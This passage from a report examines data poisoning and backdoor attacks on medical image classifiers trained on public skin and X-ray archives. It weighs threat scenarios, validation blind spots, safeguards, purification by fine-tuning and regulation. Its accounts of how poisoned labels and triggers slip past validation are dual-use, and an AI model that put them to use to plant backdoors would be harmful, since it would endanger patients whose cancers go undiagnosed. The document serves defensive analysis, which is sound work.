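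| D1: attacker corrupts a vendor's foundation model | 50–200 institutions affected at once | Over 1 year | Medium |

Abtahi and colleagues call the eight scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". They based the detection times on expert judgement. Only A1, B1 and D1 involve models that read medical images, and none of the eight begins with an outsider uploading images to a public archive.

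A1 is closest to the attack on a group described above, but the evidence for it comes from a different kind of attack. Abtahi and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter images at the time of use, so the patients' demographic features have to act as the trigger. The success rates they cite are for inputs that contain a trigger, and in *BadNets*, one of the two studies behind A1, the trigger was an artificial pattern such as a patch. Unlike a patch, a demographic group also appears in correctly labelled X-rays, which counteract the false labels.

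The insider in A1 also has access to the hospital's image store, as Mangaokar and colleagues' attacker must, and could use it to alter individual scans immediately. Poisoning takes longer to have an effect, so it would make sense only for an insider who wanted the harm to continue without further action, or to spread to other hospitals.

### The record of incidents

In Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), an interviewer asked Abtahi whether he was suggesting that such attacks were under way, and he answered "No". The known cases of poisoning outside the laboratory, such as Tay and Gmail's spam filter, didn't involve medical images.

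AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, an unsigned web page, claims that an intruder attacked the chest X-ray system of an NHS trust, one of the bodies that run England's public hospitals, and altered 340 to 400 images over about six weeks in 2026. The page doesn't name the trust or the vendor, and no independent report seems to confirm the story. Even if it is true, it isn't a case of poisoning, because the intruder altered images being sent to a model that had already been trained.

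The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to poison these datasets, though it isn't evidence of hidden attacks either. A successful attack on one group of patients would look like an ordinary weakness of the model, and few people compare a mirrored copy of a dataset with the original.

### From archive to clinic

A poisoned archive image can harm patients only if a model trained on it is used in their care. Half of England's NHS trusts already use AI on chest X-rays, and all of them should by 2029, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026). The announcement doesn't identify the images used to train these products. Anyone estimating how far poison in a public archive would spread would need that information from each manufacturer.

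Grosse and colleagues surveyed AI practitioners, about 15% of them at health care companies. Most respondents, 72%, said that outsiders had no access to their training data. Of these, 47% used no public data, while 17% took more than half of their data from public sources. Companies with more mature AI tended to use less public data. If that also holds for medical products, those in clinical use may depend less on public archives than research models do, but the survey doesn't report this result for medicine alone.

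Public data can also enter a product indirectly, through a model that someone else trained. Of the respondents, 48% took a third party's model and trained it further on their own data. Scenario D1 follows this route. The attacker adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples while a vendor trains a foundation model, and hospitals then adapt the model. A hospital could therefore receive a backdoor even if it never downloads data from an archive.

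How the hospital trains the model affects whether the backdoor survives. Each training step changes the weights to reduce errors on the hospital's images. If none of those images contain the trigger, training won't directly correct the backdoor, which may fade only if other weight changes happen to disturb it. If the hospital replaces the final layer, the network may still detect the trigger, but the new layer determines how it affects the output. A trigger that once caused a "benign" output could then have no effect or a different one, especially if the hospital uses other diagnoses.

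Abtahi and colleagues write that the backdoor in D1 persists through this further training, but they are describing backdoors designed to last. In Kurita and colleagues' experiments on language models, a backdoor built to resist the victim's training was more reliable than a simple one. The attacker in those experiments set the model's weights, which a contributor who adds 100 images to an archive can't do, so the simple backdoor may be the closer comparison.

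### What validation can and cannot catch

Before a hospital uses a model, it measures the model's accuracy on a test set. If a share ε of the test images contain the trigger, then

measured accuracy = (1 − ε) × accuracy on clean images + ε × accuracy on triggered images.

An ordinary test set has no triggered images, so ε is zero and the second term disappears. If the hospital's model is right on 90% of clean images and 5% of triggered ones, it scores 90% on this test set, the same as a model with no backdoor. Khan and colleagues base their threat model on this, because standard validation uses only clean data.

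Even if 1% of the test images had the trigger, measured accuracy would fall only to about 89.2%. In a test of 2,000 images, chance alone often causes a difference of that size. Nwadike and colleagues tried this with their poisoned X-ray model. Its best AUROC was about 0.85 when 0.1% of the test images had the trigger, 0.847 at 1%, and 0.761 at 10%. An attacker who used the backdoor sparingly could therefore escape routine monitoring.

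A general loss of accuracy is much easier to see. If poisoning reduced accuracy from 90% to 85%, the model would make about 100 more errors on the 2,000 images, while chance usually changes the count by only about 13. If the hospital had an earlier model or a published result for comparison, it would see that the new model was worse than expected, though it might not suspect an attack.

Harm to a small group is harder to detect. Suppose the test set includes ten melanomas on dark skin, and the poisoned model misses three of them where a clean model would miss one on average. The extra misses lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Even if the hospital checks this group separately, the result could easily be bad luck, because a clean model would miss three or more of the ten about 7% of the time. The hospital would need more such cases to be sure.

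If the hospital tested the model on images from its own patients, those images would be free of the attacker's false labels, but they would still lack the trigger.

Doctors provide another check after validation. In the NHS, the chest X-ray software is a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists, who can still see a tumour that the software has missed. This check protects patients less if doctors come to rely on the software, or if a hospital uses it to decide which images a doctor looks at first.

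### Slow detection and scarce access

People who think the risk is underrated point mainly to how long an attack could go unnoticed. In the newspaper article *Veneno digital*, Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues (2026) argue that standard quality checks can't detect this kind of sabotage and that the harm will already be done when someone finds it. They also treat it as settled that 100 to 500 samples are enough for an attack, without the confidence ratings given in the research paper.

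Part of their argument is that finding a subtle attack may require comparing the records of thousands of patients across hospitals, which European and American privacy laws restrict. The paper describes these restrictions as practical hurdles that hospitals can overcome. The restrictions also matter less for images in a public archive, which anyone can inspect for tampering, but investigators would still need private patient records to find out whether a model had missed more cancers in one group.

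Grosse and colleagues give the main evidence for the opposite view, that published attacks assume access few real attackers have. Of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier review, 20 altered 10% to 30% of the training data. Yet only 6.6% of the survey's respondents said outsiders could access their training data, and 4.7% said outsiders could access both the training data and the model's inputs, which a backdoor attack requires.

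The 4.7% figure probably understates the opportunity for someone who poisons a public archive, because it counts access to a company's final training set, which the company can keep closed even if it contains public images. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data could enter this way, and add that nobody knows what quality checks companies apply to the public data they use.

Slow detection makes a successful attack more harmful, but it doesn't help an attacker get images into an archive or a trigger into a clinic. Using poisoning to commit fraud or harm one patient requires access when the model is used, which is a strong reason to expect attackers to choose other methods. This is less reassuring for attacks on a group of patients, which need no access to the clinic and are also the hardest to find in validation.

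## Which safeguards remove which of the attacker's assumptions?

Archives can make it harder for an attacker to add images, and publishers can make later changes easy to detect. Keeping the training data secret helps much less, because an attacker can plant the simplest backdoors without knowing it. After download, a developer can find many duplicates and false labels, but a clean-label backdoor could pass most of the available checks. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warn that an attacker who adapts may get around any single published defence, and recommend combining several measures.

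### Making it harder to add or relabel images

An archive can ask an institution to confirm that an uploader works there. ISIC may already do this, though its upload instructions don't describe it. The check would stop a stranger from submitting 100 images in a hospital's name, but not a dishonest employee.

A second reading makes it harder to get false labels into the archive. A dermatologist diagnoses each image without seeing the contributor's label, and the archive investigates any disagreement. Suppose each reader overlooks one false label in five. If the readers' mistakes are independent, 20 of 100 false labels get past one reader and 4 get past two. In practice more would get through, because an attacker can choose lesions that are hard to diagnose from a photograph. Clean-label images, which are altered but correctly labeled, would get past any number of readers who check only the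 diagnosis.

Reading a random sample takes less work. A dermatologist who reads 500 of the hospital's 25,000 public images has an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the 100 poisoned ones. But the sample would include only two on average, and two wrong labels would look like ordinary mistakes. Berghoff and colleagues recommend checking such samples when outsiders or software have labelled the data, and checking the reliability of employees who label by hand.

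A pathology report is better evidence for a label than a second look at the photograph. An archive could ask contributors for the report on each biopsied lesion, with the patient's name removed, and compare it with the label. But most benign lesions have no report. A developer who trained only on biopsied lesions would keep about 2,000 images from ISIC's 2020 set, and the benign ones would be unusual, since doctors mostly biopsy moles that worry them.

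Existing reviews of datasets often have aims other than detecting poisoning. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* describes a manual review of every image, which removed overview photographs, pictures with identifying details such as tattoos, blurred images, and certain kinds of lesion that the dataset doesn't cover. A melanoma falsely labeled "benign" could pass all of these checks.

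### Making later changes visible

A list of hashes lets a user detect any change to a file, as long as an intruder can't change the list too. The publisher can protect the list with a digital signature, which is made with a secret key kept away from the download server. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who altered 100 images and their hashes couldn't sign the new list without the secret key.

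A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the publisher released. Berghoff and colleagues point out that cryptography can protect a dataset from tampering during transmission, but nobody can be sure that even a trusted source's data were correct to begin with. If ISIC accepted the 100 poisoned images before signing, the signed list would include their hashes.

Contributors could compute hashes earlier, at the clinic, but curators often have good reasons to change an image afterwards. The HAM10000 team corrected the colour and brightness of some images by hand, which would have changed their hashes.

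Frozen versions prevent silent changes, but they also preserve mistakes. Rotemberg and colleagues left the 425 duplicates in ISIC's 2020 dataset so the set would still match the competition's data, and published a list of them instead. They promise to note any later change on the web page that the dataset's DOI links to. A publisher could handle poisoned images the same way, but only developers who checked the page would know to remove them.

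With very little effort, the hospital can download the images from the publisher, record the date, and keep the image identifiers and its own hashes. If ISIC later withdraws some images, the hospital can then check whether it trained on them.

### Keeping the training data secret

A hospital could refuse to say which archives it used, or add private images to its training data. Either measure hinders only attackers who need a good estimate of the training set. Esfandiari and colleagues reject secrecy about a model's design as a defence, and a list of training datasets is probably no easier to keep secret. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from telling whether a problem in an archive affected the hospital's model.

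A hospital's private images are more useful as trusted data than as a secret. The hospital can test a model on them or train the model on them to weaken a backdoor, and both uses work even if the attacker knows the images exist. But the hospital can't fairly test the model on images it used for training.

### Finding duplicates and wrong labels

Widely used skin datasets contain many ordinary errors that their creators' checks didn't catch. Abhishek and colleagues audited Fitzpatrick17k, which contains 16,577 photographs from two online atlases. They used a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then measured the similarity of all 137 million pairs.

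The researchers found 6,622 pairs of images with a similarity above 0.90. Of these, 2,498 pairs had two different diagnoses, though some may show different lesions that look alike. A person checked the 1,425 pairs above 0.95 and confirmed that 1,402 were duplicates. Of those 1,425 pairs, 93 had conflicting diagnoses, a more reliable figure than the 2,498. The dataset also contained pictures of plants and animals. Removing duplicates and irrelevant images left 11,394 images, 31% fewer than before.

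In DermaMNIST, which uses smaller copies of the HAM10000 images, 1,006 of the 7,470 lesions appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. This overlap can inflate a model's score and could also hide poisoning. If an attacker labelled several photographs of one melanoma "benign", some could end up in the training set and others in the test set, where repeating the false label would count as correct.

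These errors show that a popular dataset can contain about as many conflicting labels as the hospital's attacker would add, and that users may not notice them for years. None of the errors is evidence of an attack.

Simpler checks miss many duplicates. Every image in Fitzpatrick17k has a different MD5 hash, so comparing hashes would have found none of its duplicates. For *DERM12345*, another skin dataset, a comparison of file sizes found 280 duplicates. That check would usually miss a copy that someone has cropped, resaved or marked with a trigger, because the file size would be different.

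A similarity search could catch an attacker who adds a small trigger to an archive photograph and uploads it again with a false label. The network would probably place the altered copy close to the original, and the two labels would conflict. If the attacker took new photographs, the search would have no original to match.

Software can also look for wrong labels. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) uses a program called SelfClean, which learns to represent a dataset's images without using their labels. SelfClean then compares each image's distance from images with the same label to its distance from images with different labels. A melanoma labelled "benign" should be closer to other melanomas than to benign lesions, so SelfClean would put it near the top of a list for reviewers to check. A correctly labelled mole with a faint trigger would probably be far down the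 list.

### Fine-tuning on trusted images

The hospital could train the model on the 25,000 public images first and then fine-tune it on the 5,000 private ones, which the attacker did not alter, instead of mixing all 30,000.

In an early test of this approach, *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* trained models on 76% of a dataset, including poisoned images, then fine-tuned them on a clean 19%. On flower photographs with a black square as the trigger, the attack success rate fell from 75% to 8% for a ResNet-50 and from 65% to 18% for NasNet, a larger network. Accuracy on clean images didn't fall. Strong triggers that covered the whole image sometimes survived, but the researchers concluded that a few passes through clean data could make a backdoor ineffective.

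In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) later tested fine-tuning against four attacks on CIFAR-10. It worked when the attacker had poisoned 10% or 20% of the images, but mostly failed at lower rates. The table gives averages for poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Treatment of the poisoned model | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
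|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Retrain the final layer | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Retrain the whole network | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| Reset the final layer, then retrain the whole network | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| Reset the final layer and freeze it, then retrain the rest | 15.1% | 91.8% |

The hospital's attacker has poisoned 0.4% of the public images, slightly less than the lowest rate in this test. Min and colleagues attribute the failure to how the network represents the poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, these images form a separate cluster, and a small change to the final layer can give the cluster a new label. At 1%, they are mixed in with ordinary images of the target class, so the rest of the network has to change too.

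Their own method forces that change. It resets the final layer's weights w and retrains the whole network to minimise

loss on clean images + α⟨w, w₀⟩,

while keeping the length of w fixed. Here w₀ stands for the poisoned model's final-layer weights. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when the two sets of weights point the same way, so the penalty pushes w away from w₀, and the earlier layers must adapt. A larger α gives more protection from the backdoor, at some risk to accuracy. Min and colleagues report that the method worked well with as few as 50 clean images.

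Results on medical images also suggest that changing the last layers isn't enough to remove a backdoor. *X-Mark* (2026) describes a hidden mark that lets the owner of medical images show that someone trained a model on them. The mark works like a backdoor but was designed to last. Fine-tuning the final layers on clean images for up to 100 passes had little or no effect on it. Pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean images barely use, reduced accuracy but left the mark working.

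*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found that, in models that outline objects in an image, fine-tuning on more clean data weakened backdoors more, while pruning barely affected them. Khan and colleagues tested a defence for medical models that hospitals adapt by training a prompt. Across six sets of chest X-rays and tissue images, the defence weakened backdoors more consistently than altering the input images did, and mostly preserved accuracy on clean images.

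The choice of trusted images also matters. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared clean images from the original training set with images from other sources. Images from other sources sometimes removed a backdoor better, but they reduced the model's accuracy. Even a change in brightness was enough to reduce it. The hospital's private images probably differ from the archive's in similar ways, but a loss of accuracy on archive images may not matter to the hospital if the model gets better on its own patients.

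### Statistical detection

Esfandiari and colleagues instead try to detect whether someone has tampered with a dataset at all. They argue that effective poison must leave a statistical difference between the clean and poisoned data, and offer a test for it. They prove only that the test does better than guessing. In experiments with small everyday pictures and traffic signs, its error rates were close to those of the best existing detector.

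The guarantee holds only if the data source was clean at some point and the clean data are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their probability. A growing archive may not be exchangeable, because when a new clinic joins with a different camera, later images differ from earlier ones even if nobody has poisoned them. The test might suit a mirror whose uploader has resized every file, since the hashes no longer match the originals, but the resizing itself could cause a false alarm.

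Poisoned images are also so rare that a detector that judges images one by one can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among the hospital's 25,000 public images, 100 of which are poisoned, it would flag 90 poisoned images and 249 clean ones. Reviewers could check all 339, but about three quarters would be false alarms, and if the poison were clean-label, the reviewers might see nothing wrong with the other 90.

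### Retraining without one contributor

The hospital can also look for a contributor whose images make the model worse for some group of patients. Suppose the 25,000 public images come from ten contributors, with 2,500 images each. One contributor, clinic D, supplied the 100 poisoned images, which show melanomas on dark skin but are labelled "benign". The hospital also has 2,000 images of its own patients, with confirmed diagnoses, that it has kept out of training.

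The procedure has four steps:

1. Train five models on all the data, from different random starting weights, and take the majority answer for each test image.
2. Remove 2,500 public images at random and do the same, to see the effect of having less data.
3. Put those images back, remove one contributor's images, and train five models again. Repeat this for each contributor.
4. Count the errors separately for melanomas and benign lesions, on lighter and darker skin.

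Removing honest data usually leads to slightly more errors. A sharp fall in one group's errors is therefore suspicious. The results for melanomas might look like this:

| Training data | Missed on lighter skin, of 360 | Missed on darker skin, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| All contributors | 36 | 14 |
| Without 2,500 random images | 37 | 15 |
| Without one of the nine honest contributors | 35 to 41 | 13 to 16 |
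| Without clinic D | 38 | 5 |

The problem is visible in the separate count for darker skin but would barely show in overall accuracy, because the model without clinic D makes only seven fewer errors on the 400 melanomas.

Even so, the result could be chance. Suppose removing clinic D corrected ten of the 40 answers and spoiled one. If D's images made no difference, a result at least that good would occur about 0.6% of the time. But the hospital has compared ten contributors across four groups. If those 40 comparisons were independent, at least one would be this good by chance about a fifth of the time. The hospital should therefore have a dermatologist reread clinic D's benign images of dark skin and ask the clinic for its pathology reports.

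There could also be an innocent explanation, such as a different camera or a different way of labelling borderline cases. Sources can differ greatly without any attack. Abhishek and colleagues trained a model on their cleaned version of Fitzpatrick17k to recognise 114 conditions, and it classified 24% of a random test set correctly. When they trained on one of the dataset's two atlases and tested on the other, accuracy was 17% in one direction and 5% in the other, though the smaller training sets explain part of the drop.

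The procedure would miss a backdoor, because the hospital's test images don't contain the trigger. It would also probably miss an error on a single chosen photograph. If the attacker had spread the 100 images evenly over all ten contributors, removing any one contributor would leave 90 of the images in place. Someone who alters a mirror can easily spread images this way, and a mirror may not record which contributor supplied each image.

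The procedure needs a modest amount of computing. Its 60 training runs would take ten days on one graphics processor if each took four hours. Assembling the test set is likely to be harder, because the hospital needs enough confirmed melanomas in every patient group, and at many hospitals 40 melanomas on dark skin could take years to collect.

Abtahi and colleagues propose a check that needs no retraining. A hospital would run several models side by side, such as older versions and products from other companies. If they began to disagree mainly about one group of patients, the hospital would investigate. The researchers describe the check as untested and haven't measured its cost or how many false alarms it would raise. It would fail if all the models had learned from the same poisoned archive.

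### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions data poisoning and requires makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because an outside body has to assess it before sale. Abtahi and colleagues write that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a particular test, but a manufacturer that ignored poisoning altogether would have trouble complying with it.

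The duty doesn't apply to medical devices yet. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, but FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers. Abtahi and colleagues say that existing FDA frameworks focus more on whether a device's performance drifts over time than on whether the device can withstand an attack. They want manufacturers to be required to test for poisoning before approval and monitor for it afterwards.

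The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies also published advice on AI data security in 2025. It includes checking the source of data when collecting it and running quality controls, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. It is meant for government agencies, critical infrastructure operators and private companies in general, so it isn't specific to medicine.

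The AI Act's duty and the FDA's guidance are aimed at device manufacturers. An archive that only publishes images generally has no matching duty to check them for poisoning, so the manufacturer must check them or show that the archive has done so.

### Whether privacy law prevents audits

Abtahi and colleagues base their argument about privacy law mainly on the scenario in which fake patients tell doctors scripted stories. To notice the pattern, a hospital would have to compare many patients' records, which requires consent or another legal basis. The hospital might need evidence of an attack to justify the search, but it could get that evidence only by searching. Abtahi and colleagues say most institutions avoid large searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

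But Abtahi and colleagues also list legal routes for such work. American hospitals can use records for their own operations, or for research with safeguards such as ethics approval and the removal of identifying details. European law recognises legitimate security interests. The AI Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions to find and correct bias.

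Hospitals can run many audits of an image classifier without sharing records. Each hospital can count its own missed melanomas by patient group and share only the totals. If a clean model misses 10% of melanomas on dark skin, three misses among ten at a single hospital could easily be chance. But if ten hospitals using the same model each had that result, the 30 misses among 100 patients would be more than six standard deviations above the expected ten.

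Such small counts can sometimes identify a patient, so the hospitals might have to send the counts to a trusted body that publishes only the sum. The hospitals would also need to record skin tone the same way. They would need to confirm diagnoses independently of the model, because a melanoma that everyone believes is benign is never counted.
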